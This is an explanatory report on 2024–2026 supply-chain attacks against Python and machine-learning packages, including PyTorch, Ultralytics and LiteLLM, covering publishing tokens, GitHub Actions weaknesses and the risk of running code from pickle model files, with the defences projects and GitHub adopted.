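In May, before the agent-framework incident, somebody uploaded three malicious versions of durabletask, another Microsoft Python package, within 35 minutes. StepSecurity found no matching tags, releases or build runs, and Read attributes the attack to a stolen PyPI token. Read has found no link between the two incidents. With its resources, Microsoft can hardly blame cost for leaving long-lived upload tokens in use, and after May it knew the risk. If the agent-framework attacker also used a token, the simplest explanation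 is that nobody had the job of finding and deleting old tokens across hundreds of packages.

The two safeguards cover the main routes to a malicious release unequally:

| What the attacker controls | Trusted Publishing, with old tokens deleted | Checking attestations against earlier releases |
|---|---|---|
| A copied upload token | Leaves no lasting token to copy | Exposes the release if earlier ones had attestations |
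| A maintainer's PyPI account | No effect, since the attacker can create a new token | Exposes it if the user also checks the repository's name |
| The project's release workflow | No effect | No effect |

Attackers have also begun to target the short-lived identities. Version 1.26.2 of agent-framework looked for GitHub workflows with permission to request identity tokens, the permission Trusted Publishing needs, and used that permission to request tokens for Microsoft's Azure cloud. A project can reduce this risk by publishing from a separate job that installs only the publishing tool.

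Neither safeguard helps against attacks from inside the release workflow. In a census of JavaScript malware, Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers had published through the projects' own Trusted Publishers, and pnpm's rule flagged none of them.

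## Build servers that run strangers' code: PyTorch and Ultralytics

An attacker inside the release workflow can publish under the project's own identity, and open-source projects have trouble keeping attackers out because they have to run code from people they don't know. Anyone can propose a change to PyTorch, and the maintainers have to run it to find out whether it compiles and passes the tests before they accept it. Code isolation makes this reasonably safe if the machine that runs a stranger's code has no credentials and can't affect later builds.

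GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, normally discards each machine it hosts after one job. Machines that a project connects itself, which GitHub calls self-hosted runners, persist by default, so a program that one job leaves behind can still be running during the next. A project can make its own machines temporary by renting a new cloud machine for each job, but someone then has to maintain the system that does this, and every job starts on an empty machine.

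OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice, says in its *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* that public projects should generally never use self-hosted machines. Many machine learning projects can't follow this advice because they have to test on graphics processors. For projects that need self-hosted machines, OWASP recommends temporary machines and a maintainer's approval for every run that an outside contributor starts.

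### How outsiders reached PyTorch's machines

In 2023, the security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan showed that an outside contributor could take control of some of PyTorch's self-hosted machines. PyTorch reused these machines from one job to the next, and it apparently still used GitHub's default approval rule, under which only people who had never contributed needed permission to run tests. Stawinski and Khan became contributors by correcting a typo. PyTorch's machines then ran the code in their next proposed change without anyone approving it.

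That code stayed on the machines after its job ended and was still there when later jobs loaded credentials. According to DevClass' *Spotlight on GitHub self-hosted runners again as researcher demonstrates attack on PyTorch*, the researchers could have uploaded malicious PyTorch releases to GitHub and to Amazon's cloud storage, and potentially added code to the main repository. Two of the credentials gave access to more than 93 repositories. As proof, they added Stawinski's name to the title of a PyTorch release.

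It is unclear how long the machines had been open to this. Another researcher had run code on one of them earlier in 2023 and received a $10,000 reward, so PyTorch had already been warned. Stawinski and Khan reported their findings on 9 August to Meta, which handled such reports for PyTorch. Meta told them on 16 October, 68 days later, that it considered the problem mitigated, but they disagreed. In December it paid them $5,000, plus 10% for the delay. Stawinski believed that no malicious attacker had exploited the weakness before them. This would be hard to confirm, because PyTorch ran so many jobs that its list of past runs reached GitHub's limit within days.

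The researchers mainly recommended requiring approval for all outside contributors. SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain* quotes Stawinski calling this a "no-brainer". In January 2024, Stawinski wrote that PyTorch had chosen other controls instead. PyTorch's later policy, *Document CI/CD security philosophy*, does require approval for contributors who aren't project members, partly because powerful machines attract people who want free computing.

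Approving jobs takes maintainers' time, so PyTorch readily gives regular contributors write access to the repository, which lets them start jobs without approval. This also gives attackers more accounts to steal. To limit the damage a stolen account could do, PyTorch allows only administrators and an automated merge bot to change the main and release branches, and the bot first checks that the right people have reviewed the change.

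PyTorch also kept some persistent machines for tests because they are more readily available and use resources more efficiently. The policy accepts that an attacker might control one of them, and therefore keeps valuable credentials away. Releases have stricter rules:

- Every build and upload runs on a temporary machine.
- Every build starts from scratch, without reusing parts of earlier builds.
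- Upload jobs can run only from protected branches.
- The credentials for publishing to PyPI and PyTorch's own server are never stored on GitHub, so a person has to complete each release by hand.

PyTorch doesn't say how much money these rules cost, but it does say that building from scratch is much slower than building from a cache (files saved from earlier builds) and that publishing takes an extra manual step. The manual step adds little work for a project that releases every eight weeks. The slower builds are probably a bigger burden, since PyTorch also publishes nightly versions for many combinations of hardware and Python version.

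The specialists in Ladisa and colleagues' survey rated code isolation as one of the most expensive safeguards, and a fleet of temporary machines with graphics processors is expensive. The approval setting requires only attention, but well-funded projects had neglected it too. SecurityWeek reports that the same researchers found they could compromise releases of Microsoft's DeepSpeed and could give explicit steps for compromising TensorFlow's. The Apache Software Foundation requires approval by default before its projects build changes from people without commit rights, so individual projects don't have to turn the setting on themselves.

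### How an attacker used Ultralytics' build cache

Running each job on a fresh machine does little to isolate the jobs if they share a cache. In December 2024, an attacker used the cache of the object-detection project Ultralytics to put a cryptocurrency miner into its releases.

The attacker got in through a workflow with an unsafe trigger (the event that starts the workflow). GitHub has two main triggers for proposed changes. The ordinary one, `pull_request`, runs an outsider's code with read-only access and no secrets. The other, `pull_request_target`, gives the job access to the project's secrets. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that this trigger is meant for tasks such as labelling pull requests and is safe as long as it runs only the project's own code. Ultralytics used it in a workflow that ran the outsider's code and inserted the name of the outsider's branch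 into a command, so text in the name could act as part of the command.

This gave the attacker enough access to alter the build cache. The release workflow later built the altered files into versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42. Both versions had valid attestations, which didn't protect users but helped the investigators. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attestations showed that these releases had come through the project's own workflow, so the malicious code had to be in the repository or inserted during the build.

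Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had no attestations. The attacker uploaded them with a PyPI token that was available to the workflow, possibly left over from before Ultralytics adopted Trusted Publishing. Nobody had revoked the token after the first two malicious releases.

The attack ran from 4 to 7 December, and the malicious versions were available for more than 12 hours, according to Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*. Users discovered it. One reported that the package on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub, and another that a processor was running at 100%, according to Gooding (2024) in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*. Projects built on Ultralytics, including the image-generation tool ComfyUI, noticed the mining independently, according to Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) in *Securing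 the AI Supply Chain*. Mining is easy to notice because it slows the computer down.

Ultralytics' maintainers knew about at least part of the problem. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026), a written version of a conference talk, reports that the flaw with branch names had been reported and fixed in August 2024. Another change brought it back ten days after the project published its security advisory. An automatic check on every change to the workflows might well have caught this without relying on everyone to remember why the original fix was made.

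PyPI's analysis doesn't cover what Ultralytics changed afterwards or how much work the changes took, but most of the remedies PyPI recommends to publishers require little effort. Revoking an unused token takes minutes. Building without a shared cache makes every release slower, as it does for PyTorch, but Ultralytics is mostly Python code and has much less to compile.

### How many projects follow PyPI's advice

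After the attacks on Ultralytics and LiteLLM, PyPI recommended five practices for workflows:

1. Avoid triggers that outsiders can use to reach secrets, especially `pull_request_target`.
2. Treat titles, branch names and other text from outsiders as untrusted, and never insert it directly into a command.
3. Pin actions, which are ready-made workflow steps from other repositories, to a commit. An action's owner, or an attacker with the owner's credentials, can move a version tag to different code, but a commit's hash always identifies the same code.
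4. Require a maintainer's review before a workflow can publish.
5. Check the workflows with zizmor, a free program that reads the files and reports unsafe settings.

In May 2026, *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* applied the fifth practice by running zizmor on the GitHub repositories linked from PyPI, about 152,000 of which had workflows. The table gives the number of repositories with at least one problem of each kind.

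| Problem that zizmor found | Repositories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow doesn't limit its own permissions | 102,235 | 67% |
| Action not pinned to a commit | 85,774 | 56% |
| Text inserted directly into a command | 21,166 | 14% |
| Release build may use a cache that less trusted jobs can alter | 15,371 | 10% |
| Risky trigger | 7,025 | 5% |

These repositories contain Python software of every kind, and the Scorecard results for TensorFlow and transformers suggest that machine learning projects vary widely. The table has no row for reviews before publishing, because that setting is on GitHub's website and zizmor reads only files.

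The most common problems exist by default and remain until maintainers fix them. A workflow that doesn't set its own permissions gets the repository's default, which for repositories created before February 2023 included permission to change the code. Most published instructions refer to actions by tag, as does the study's own example of a well-protected release workflow. *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026) observes that the workflows behind recent attacks look like the examples in GitHub's documentation. Maintainers who copied those examples had little reason to suspect a problem.

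Most of these findings aren't dangerous by themselves. Among the 21,166 repositories that insert text into commands, an outsider can control the text in only 1,396. In 99 of those, the workflow has a trigger that always gives it access to secrets. Ten of the 99 also have a stored PyPI credential and write access in the same job, and the study's author was reporting the problem to their maintainers privately. More repositories, 1,348, combine a risky trigger with an exposed cache, as Ultralytics did. These counts are upper limits, since settings that zizmor can't see may block an attack.

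A maintainer may reasonably put aside a long list of mostly harmless warnings, but the list can include a serious one. In April 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of the Python package elementary-data after leaving a GitHub comment that one of the package's workflows ran as a command. A zizmor scan run for the study three weeks earlier had flagged the line that made this possible.

The check takes a few seconds, and zizmor can automatically replace all of a repository's tags with commit hashes. The popular packages requests, Flask and Django pass with no findings. zizmor is largely one person's work, although others have helped test it. Trail of Bits' *We hardened zizmor's GitHub Actions static analyzer* (2026) describes running it on 41,253 real workflows and fixing several of the bugs this exposed.

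Publicity about attacks has some effect. The study includes repeated scans of the packages that PyPI classes as critical. Between 6 and 28 April, a few weeks after the LiteLLM attack and around the time of the elementary-data attack, findings about unpinned actions fell 15%, from 7,446 to 6,320. By 11 May they had risen slightly, to 6,406. The study concludes that maintainers respond to attacks in the news and then lose interest. Two intervals are weak evidence for this, and the second was only 13 days long, but other figures are consistent with it. A year after attackers hijacked the popular action tj-actions/changed-files, 336 PyPI packages still referred to it in a way that would let the same thing happen again.

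Safe workflow settings also don't protect a project if its stored publishing token leaks. In April 2026, someone used an old token to publish a malicious version of lightning, the package for PyTorch Lightning. The study found nothing wrong with the project's workflow; the token had leaked by another route. In May, about 78% of the repositories that use PyPI's standard publishing action still relied on stored tokens. One was fsspec, a package with 616 million downloads a month that PyTorch's maintainers had declined to make an optional dependency.

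Scientific Python, a community that publishes guidance for research software, warns that attackers now target smaller packages than before because AI makes flaws easier to find and exploit. It says the volume of malicious packages in the first half of 2026 was 4.5 times that of all of 2025. Maintainers of small packages may nonetheless assume that nobody would bother to attack them.

### What GitHub changed in its defaults

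Since so many of these problems come from defaults, GitHub can fix more of them than any amount of advice to maintainers. It has made several changes since late 2025:

- From 8 December 2025, `pull_request_target` always uses the workflow file from the repository's default branch, as GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) announced. Outsiders can no longer set off an old, vulnerable version that survives on another branch.
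- In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released a version of checkout, its action for fetching a project's code, that refuses to fetch an outsider's proposed change in workflows with this trigger. Maintainers can override the refusal with a setting called `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout`.
- Workflows with this trigger can now read the default branch's cache but not write to it, unless the project opts out. This blocks the step that took the Ultralytics attacker from a test job to the releases.
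- GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) set that date for blocking the trigger in all public repositories that don't explicitly allow it. GitHub had originally planned this for 2 November, and it scheduled two trial blocks of two hours each so that maintainers could see what would stop working.

The last change should help volunteers most. *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* (Fiedler and Larson, 2026) describes turning off such triggers across the Python Software Foundation's repositories. An organization with a paid GitHub plan can do this with one policy, but on a free plan somebody has to change each repository separately. With a safe default, nobody has to change anything unless a workflow needs the trigger.

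Pinning can delay such improvements. In July, GitHub backported the new refusal to older versions of checkout, and workflows that named only a major version, such as `v4`, received it automatically. Workflows pinned to a commit did not, so maintainers who had followed PyPI's advice had to update the pin. Dependabot can propose these updates, but someone has to accept them. According to the study of PyPI repositories, pinning GitHub's own actions has little benefit anyway, because an attacker who controlled GitHub's organization could already alter the hosted machines.

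An action can also call other actions, which may be unpinned even if the first is pinned. GitHub's plans for 2026 included a lock file that would record the exact commit of every action, direct or indirect. Workflow lock files became generally available on 28 October, so it is too early to know how many projects will use them.

The new defaults would have blocked the route into Ultralytics but not the one into PyTorch, where outsiders' code ran through the ordinary `pull_request` trigger. It may help a little that GitHub now lets projects restrict who can start workflows (GitHub, 2026) and holds suspicious runs until a repository owner approves them (TechRepublic, *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*). But according to GitHub's documentation, each project is responsible for isolating its own machines and not reusing them. A project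 that tests on its own graphics processors still has to pay for temporary machines or find someone to approve outsiders' runs.

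## LiteLLM's two compromised releases in 2026

Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM twice in 2026, in March with a stolen credential and in October through the project's own release workflow. Between the two attacks, the maintainers rebuilt the release pipeline and adopted many of the safeguards described above, so the second attack tested the new arrangements.

### What LiteLLM's users stand to lose

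LiteLLM consists of a library and a gateway. The library lets a Python program call more than 100 language model services in the format that OpenAI uses. The gateway is a server that handles a whole team's requests, so the team can manage its keys and spending in one place. PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for PyTorch users, explains that the gateway keeps the team's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and other providers in one database, so an attacker who gets into the server gets all of them.

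These keys are easy to turn into money, because model providers charge by use and anyone who holds a key can run expensive models at the owner's expense. LiteLLM is also widely installed, with over 95 million downloads a month at the time of the March attack, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* on Mozilla.ai's blog. Many of those installations are on build servers and developers' machines, which often hold cloud passwords and SSH keys too.

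LiteLLM is open source, but its maintainers work for a company that sells an enterprise version. They had more money for security than volunteers would, and a compromise could drive away paying customers.

### March: a security scanner that could read publishing credentials

The March attack reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a program that searches software for known vulnerabilities, which LiteLLM ran on its build servers as a safeguard. According to Datadog Security Labs, a campaign by a group known as TeamPCP had spread through Trivy, the JavaScript registry and two security companies, Aqua Security and Checkmarx, before it reached PyPI.

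Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, named three causes:

1. Every step of the pipeline ran in one shared environment on CircleCI, a hosted build service. A program that only had to scan code could therefore read credentials meant for publishing.
2. That environment permanently held the credentials for PyPI and for two registries of Docker images. A Docker image packages a program with everything it needs to run.
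3. LiteLLM hadn't pinned Trivy, so the pipeline fetched a compromised version.

The attacker then uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI without using LiteLLM's pipeline. LiteLLM first suspected that somebody had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account, but it and PyPI now say the compromised scanner exposed an upload token. Version 1.82.7 had malicious code in one of the gateway's files. Version 1.82.8 added a `.pth` startup file, so the code ran whenever Python started. The code collected passwords, SSH keys and cloud credentials and sent them to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own. Customers who ran the official Docker image were not affected, because that image pinned its dependencies and didn't use the malicious packages.

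Fixing any one of the three causes might have prevented the compromised releases. Pinning Trivy to the hash of an earlier version would have kept the compromised one out until somebody updated the pin. In a separate environment, the compromised scanner would still have run, but without access to publishing credentials. With Trusted Publishing, the project would have had no long-lived PyPI token for the scanner to steal.

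PyPI lists four services that support Trusted Publishing (GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud Build and ActiveState). LiteLLM published through CircleCI, so it had to move its publishing to GitHub first. That may be why it still used stored tokens, although neither Dholakia nor Jaff says so.

### The pipeline LiteLLM rebuilt in a week

LiteLLM stopped all releases for about a week. It brought in Mandiant, Google's incident investigation business, and Veria Labs, a security testing firm, and checked its last 20 versions on PyPI against the source code. On 30 March it published a clean version through a new pipeline, which LiteLLM's *v1.83.0* release notes describe as rebuilt from scratch. Dholakia, in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, and Dholakia and Jaff list these changes:

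- Tests and security scans run in isolated environments, and releases come from a separate repository with its own restrictions.
- PyPI releases use Trusted Publishing.
- LiteLLM signs its Docker images with Cosign, a signing tool from the Sigstore project, and nobody can move a release's tag on Docker's registry to a different image.
- The team pinned all its GitHub actions by the end of March and planned to pin everything on CircleCI too.
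- It planned a cooldown before upgrading to new versions of packages.
- It added zizmor to catch unsafe workflow settings, and deleted roughly 6,000 old branches that an attacker might have misused.

The company also advertised for a DevOps engineer for the pipeline and a security engineer for the application. By October it had a director of security, Oliver Jensen. LiteLLM set up a bug bounty that pays $1,500 to $3,000 for flaws in the most serious category, which covers supply-chain compromises. It was still planning to add verifiable records of each build (SLSA build provenance).

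The company built most of this in a week once it had a strong reason to, though it had expert help and made no releases in the meantime. That speed suggests that neither cost nor lack of knowledge had been the main obstacle before March. The new pipeline also created some ongoing work. Dholakia and Jaffer mention in *April Townhall Updates* that it had broken the automatic publication of release notes, so somebody was publishing them by hand.

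Some of the new safeguards are themselves programs that run in the pipeline, as Trivy was. If attackers compromise one of them, the pins and isolated environments should limit what it can reach.

### October: a key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM's first updates on the October attack contained mistakes. According to PyTorchKR, the company initially thought that the attacker had found a developer's GitHub token in the logs of an internal server exposed to the internet. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, replaced this with a fuller account two days after the attack:

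1. On 27 May, a configuration file went into one of LiteLLM's public repositories. It contained the master key to the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running AI agents that propose code changes. The team soon noticed, overwrote the commit and identified the exposed keys as needing revocation, but never revoked the master key.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to get into the Agent Platform and copied a GitHub token from it. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization and gave full control of every repository.
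3. The attacker added commits to branches of internal repositories, which started workflows that collected any secrets available to them. These included the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights.
4. The attacker tried to make the release repository fetch LiteLLM's code from a malicious repository. Strict approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to disable the rules and pushed it anyway.
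5. On 21 October, the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The pipeline built, signed and published version 1.107.0.

The key was public only briefly but remained valid for at least another 136 days. Overwriting a commit gives little protection, because anyone may have already copied the file, and GitHub can still show the commit to people who know its hash. Wang's own account links to the overwritten commit. Revoking the key would have taken minutes and prevented attackers from using it.

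Wang doesn't explain why the team didn't do it, even though they knew it was necessary and it would have taken little effort. A likely explanation is that nobody was assigned to check that each key on the list no longer worked, much as Microsoft may have had nobody assigned to find old upload tokens.

The second mistake made the first far more damaging. The Agent Platform only needed to open pull requests, but somebody had set it up with a token from the organization owner's personal login. A separate account for the tool, with access to a few repositories, would have confined the attacker to those repositories. The attacker might still have stolen secrets there, since an account that can add branches can also start workflows.

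Two-factor authentication didn't help either. The command-line tool issues the token after the user has logged in with both factors, so anyone who copies the token can use it without either one. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive changes, but Wang notes that this check doesn't apply to these tokens.

Ordinary workflows could reach personal tokens, a version of the second cause LiteLLM had named in March. The new pipeline had removed the long-lived PyPI credentials, but an attacker could still collect other secrets. This may have been hard to see from outside. On 8 September, while the exposed key was still valid, LiteLLM announced an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an independent auditor examines whether a company's security controls worked over a period.

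### The relaxed approval rule

Normally, an authorized engineer had to start a LiteLLM release, and a special account tied to a physical device in the office had to approve it. Earlier in the week of the attack, the team had relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. Wang says they did so because of a temporary push to release more often and add bug fixes to older versions.

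The relaxed rule was still meant to require two people, but GitHub counted accounts, and the attacker had the tokens for both. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) likewise reports that the hackers used stolen tokens both to push the malicious packages and to approve them. A device in an office is much harder to copy than a token, and probably nobody was there to use it when the malicious release went out at about 4:40 a.m. Pacific time.

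The attack came on a Wednesday, so the relaxed rule was no more than a few days old. The attacker had had access since 10 October and could probably have seen the change, but Wang doesn't say whether the attacker was waiting for it or was lucky.

Wang adds that an attacker with the owner's token could have relaxed or removed the rule anyway, and that the attacker probably used the engineers' tokens to leave fewer traces in the audit log. Keeping the rule therefore might not have prevented the release, though it would have forced the attacker to make one more conspicuous change. The attacker had already made one by disabling the protection on the release repository, and the team apparently learned of the attack only after the malicious version was public. Another log entry would have helped only if someone had been monitoring the log or an automatic alert had flagged the change.

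Requiring approval for a release protects better against an owner's stolen token if the owner can't remove the requirement. PyTorch has something close to this, because it keeps its publishing credentials off GitHub and a person completes each release by hand. An attacker who controlled PyTorch's GitHub organization could build a malicious version but couldn't upload it with that access alone. If a project relies only on Trusted Publishing, an attacker who controls the release workflow can publish.

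That protection would be more of a burden for LiteLLM. It went from version 1.83 to 1.107 between 30 March and 21 October, or 24 new versions in 29 weeks, not counting patches and test releases. PyTorch does its manual step about once every eight weeks for its main releases. LiteLLM would need somebody available every week, and more often whenever it fixed older versions. The device rule was a similar burden, and the team dropped it during a week when it wanted to release faster.

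Surveys and automatic checks can easily miss this kind of neglect. If a researcher had asked LiteLLM's maintainers in September whether releases required approval, they could truthfully have said yes.

### What each safeguard did

The measures LiteLLM took after the March attack mostly protected well against that kind of attack, by keeping a compromised tool away from publishing credentials. But in October the attacker had an owner's account, and an owner can change almost every safeguard on GitHub.

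| Safeguard | Status in March | Status in October | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned build tools | Trivy was unpinned | GitHub actions pinned | Could have prevented the March attack; no bearing on October's |
| Isolated build stages | One shared environment | Tests, scans and releases separated | Could have prevented the March attack; no bearing on October's |
| Trusted Publishing | Long-lived PyPI token | In use | Would have left no PyPI token to steal in March; published the October release as usual |
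| Protected release repository | No separate repository | Separate, with strict approvals | Blocked the October attacker until the owner's token disabled it |
| Approval of each release | Irrelevant, because the attacker uploaded directly | Relaxed from the office device to any two engineers | The attacker supplied both accounts |
| Signed releases | Docker images unsigned | Signed by the pipeline | The malicious release had a valid signature |
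| Limits on credentials | The scanner could read every publishing credential | The Agent Platform held an unlimited owner's token | Let one compromised tool lead to a malicious release both times |
| Revoking exposed keys | Done after the attack | One key missed in May | Gave the October attacker a way in |

On the day of the attack, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker had needed to get past "multiple independent security controls". Wang's later account contradicts the claim that the controls were independent, because the strict approvals and the release rule both depended on the same GitHub organization, and the owner's token could override both.

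The team's explanation focuses on the key, and Wang writes that the attack strongly illustrated the risk of not replacing one that may have leaked. That is true, but any organization will eventually fail to replace a leaked key. The unlimited token seems to me the more serious failure, because it gave an attacker who had broken into an experimental tool control of every release.

By that stage, users had better defenses than LiteLLM did. A one-day cooldown on new releases would have kept version 1.107.0 off any machine that installed from PyPI, as would a lock file made before the attack. Checking the signature would not have helped, because LiteLLM's real pipeline had signed the release.

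Docker users were worse off than in March. According to PyTorchKR, the malicious image was available under its version number and the tags `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable`. The last three tags always point to a recent image, so LiteLLM's ban on moving release tags didn't cover them. Somebody who chose `main-stable` out of caution could still have received the malware. Naming an image by its hash avoids this. Enterprise customers, whose version LiteLLM distributes through a separate registry, were not affected.

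### How far the malicious versions spread

Several organizations published figures for the time online and the downloads:

| Attack | Measure | Figure | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | PyPI |
| March | Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes | LiteLLM |
| March | Downloads from PyPI | Over 119,000 | PyPI |
| October | Time on PyPI | 1 hour 43 minutes | Wang |
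| October | Time on Docker registries | 2 hours 34 minutes | LiteLLM, as reported by PyTorchKR |
| October | Downloads from PyPI | About 49,000 | Wiz, as reported by Martin |

The number of downloads in March already made PyPI's longer time more believable than LiteLLM's. CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool* cites another estimate of at least two hours, from the security company Sonatype.

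People took about as long to notice the October attack as the March one. In March, PyPI received the first report 79 minutes after the upload, and in October, LiteLLM became aware of the problem a little under 80 minutes after publication. Removal was much faster in October, taking about 25 minutes instead of 72. Removing the Docker images took nearly an hour longer because the team had to wake the people with registry access. Both attacks began before 5 a.m. in California, and an attacker who knows where a team lives can choose such an hour.

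The download rate also fell, from about 780 a minute in March to about 480 in October. More users may have pinned LiteLLM or turned on a cooldown by then. That would be an improvement on March, when PyPI estimated that about half of installs took the newest version. But PyPI and Wiz may have counted downloads differently, and LiteLLM's normal traffic may have changed in seven months.

A short exposure was enough to do damage. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that Wiz found the attacker testing stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload, to see which AI models the credentials gave access to. Wiz linked this to LLMjacking, in which criminals run AI services on other people's accounts. According to Wang, the attacker had already shown this interest inside LiteLLM, searching mainly for model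 providers' keys.

It is unclear how many organizations lost anything. By 26 October, none had publicly confirmed a breach connected to the release. That is weak evidence that few lost anything, since companies seldom disclose breaches voluntarily and a thief can keep a key for months before using it. Download counts don't show the number either, because one organization's build servers can account for thousands of downloads and a single download can expose all of a company's keys.

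Like version 1.82.8 in March, the October release contained code that ran every time Python started, whether or not the program used LiteLLM. PyTorchKR therefore advised affected users to delete the malicious files before reinstalling, and then to replace every secret accessible from the machine. Australian police have charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP, the group behind the March campaign. Nobody had publicly identified the October attacker when Martin wrote.

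### What LiteLLM changed after October

LiteLLM responded first by locking its public registries, removing everyone from its GitHub organization except one account it was sure of, and starting to revoke every token for every internal system and outside service. This dealt with the forgotten key and any others like it. The breadth of the response also shows how little the team could rule out after an attacker had held an owner's token for 11 days.

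On November 2, LiteLLM announced a new release schedule and a trial of a long-term support version, a type of release that normally gets fixes but no new features. If many customers move to it, the company should have less reason to rush out new versions, and haste had led it to relax the approval rule. Later that month, LiteLLM reported that Trail of Bits had finished reviewing its code under a program run with OpenAI, and that the most serious fixes would go to a private registry first. The review should make the gateway harder to break into, but neither of the year's attacks depended on a flaw in it.

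LiteLLM also replaced its stored key for signing Docker images two days after the attack, and on 15 November it stopped using a stored key. Like the attestations on PyPI, each signature now comes with a short-lived certificate that names the workflow. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* tells users to check that the certificate names the release workflow on the main branch of the project's release repository.

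This removes one more secret that an attacker could steal, but it would probably not have exposed the October release. The attacker had altered the release repository, so a certificate would still have listed the right workflow and repository. To detect the tampering, users would have had to compare the package with the source code in LiteLLM's main repository, as the company did for its last 20 versions in March. A service outside LiteLLM's GitHub organization could make that comparison automatically for every release, and an attacker with an owner's token could not switch it off.

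## Model files that can run code, and isolation inside Python

An attacker can get code onto a machine by putting it in a model file, without hijacking a package like LiteLLM. For years, the usual way of saving a PyTorch model made this easy.

### How a pickle file runs code

PyTorch saves models with pickle, a module that comes with Python and can store almost any Python object in a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, describe the kinds of instruction that matter here:

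- Some create simple values, such as numbers and lists.
- Some import a function or class by name, from any module on the machine.
- Some call an imported function with arguments that the file supplies.

A harmless model file needs instructions that import and call functions to rebuild the model's tensors (its arrays of learned numbers). An attacker can use the same instructions to import and call a function that runs operating-system commands. The command runs while the file is loading, before the user has done anything with the model. Security researchers have publicized this danger since 2011.

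Hugging Face released an alternative format, safetensors, in September 2022. According to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025), a safetensors file starts with the length of its header, followed by the header, which lists each tensor's name, number type and shape, and then the numbers themselves. The format has no instruction for importing or calling anything, so a loader only has to copy numbers into memory. Kellas and colleagues note that safetensors has also had independent security audits.

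The drawback is that a safetensors file can't include the model's architecture, meaning the calculations that use the numbers in the file. The user has to get that code somewhere else, usually from a library.

### How far safetensors has replaced pickle

To move older models to safetensors, Hugging Face built a tool that converts a PyTorch file and opens a pull request with the result. Anyone can request a conversion for any public repository. Casey and colleagues studied 1,032 repositories that were older than safetensors and still active in 2024. They found 418 commits that added safetensors files, and 95.7% of these came from the tool, so in most cases the owner only had to accept a pull request.

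The conversion tool had opened pull requests in 35,094 repositories, and 83.5% of the requests were still open. Some owners had never asked for a conversion, others wanted to check that the converted model behaved the same, and a few reported corrupted files or worse results.

When owners did accept, they nearly always (98.7%) kept the old PyTorch file too, so a program that loads the old file is still loading a pickle. In February 2024, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could hijack the converter itself, because it opened submitted models with PyTorch's unsafe loader.

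New models were easier to switch to safetensors. Transformers began saving in that format by default in November 2023, and most of the commits that added safetensors files without the converter came after that month. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes safetensors as the default format for many leading models, with built-in support in Transformers and in vLLM, a program for serving language models. The safetensors project had joined the PyTorch Foundation by April 2026, according to Pyrastra's *PyTorch 2.10 Is Out, Safetensors Joined the Foundation*.

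The table combines an estimate cited in *PickleFuzzer* (2026) with counts by Kellas and colleagues and by Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*.

| Period | Models or repositories counted | Share with pickle |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Openly shared models | 80% |
| March 2025 | 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month | 44.9% |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | 10,023 repositories created in that year, with more than 1,000 downloads a month | 9.3% |

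The last row covers only models created since July 2025, so pickle's share of all popular models may still be higher than 9.3%. Qin and colleagues checked whether suspicious files contained pickle, while Kellas and colleagues went by file extensions. That difference probably explains little of the drop, since only 580 of the 10,125 files that Qin and colleagues suspected turned out not to contain pickle. The likelier explanation is that new models mostly avoid pickle and old ones stay in use.

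Download counts can overstate the use of pickle because they don't show which file people took from a repository. Repositories containing pickle had about 500 million downloads a month in early 2023 and 2.1 billion in March 2025. About 1.7 billion of the March 2025 downloads went to repositories that also offered safetensors, and just over 400 million went to repositories with only pickle.

### PyTorch's restricted loader

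PyTorch has made pickle files safer to open as well. Since late 2022, its loading function, `torch.load`, has had a `weights_only` setting. With it on, the loader runs only the functions needed to rebuild tensors and some simple types, and according to PyTorch's documentation, it can't import anything else.

At first, users had to turn the setting on. PyTorch began warning in version 2.4 that this would change, and version 2.6 turned the setting on by default in early 2025. In PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, the developers explained that pickle can run any function and pointed to a ByteDance intern's recent attack on large computing clusters. In the release notes, they called the new default an important security improvement and warned that it would break existing code.

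PyTorch's new default, a restricted loader, broke some models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle files, and in 219 of them (15.4%) at least one model needed a function that the restricted loader forbids. Users can add functions to the permitted list, but then they have to judge which ones are safe. The maintainers of flair, a library for analyzing text, turned the restriction off in their own loading code, so the new default doesn't protect people who load flair models, and they may never find out.
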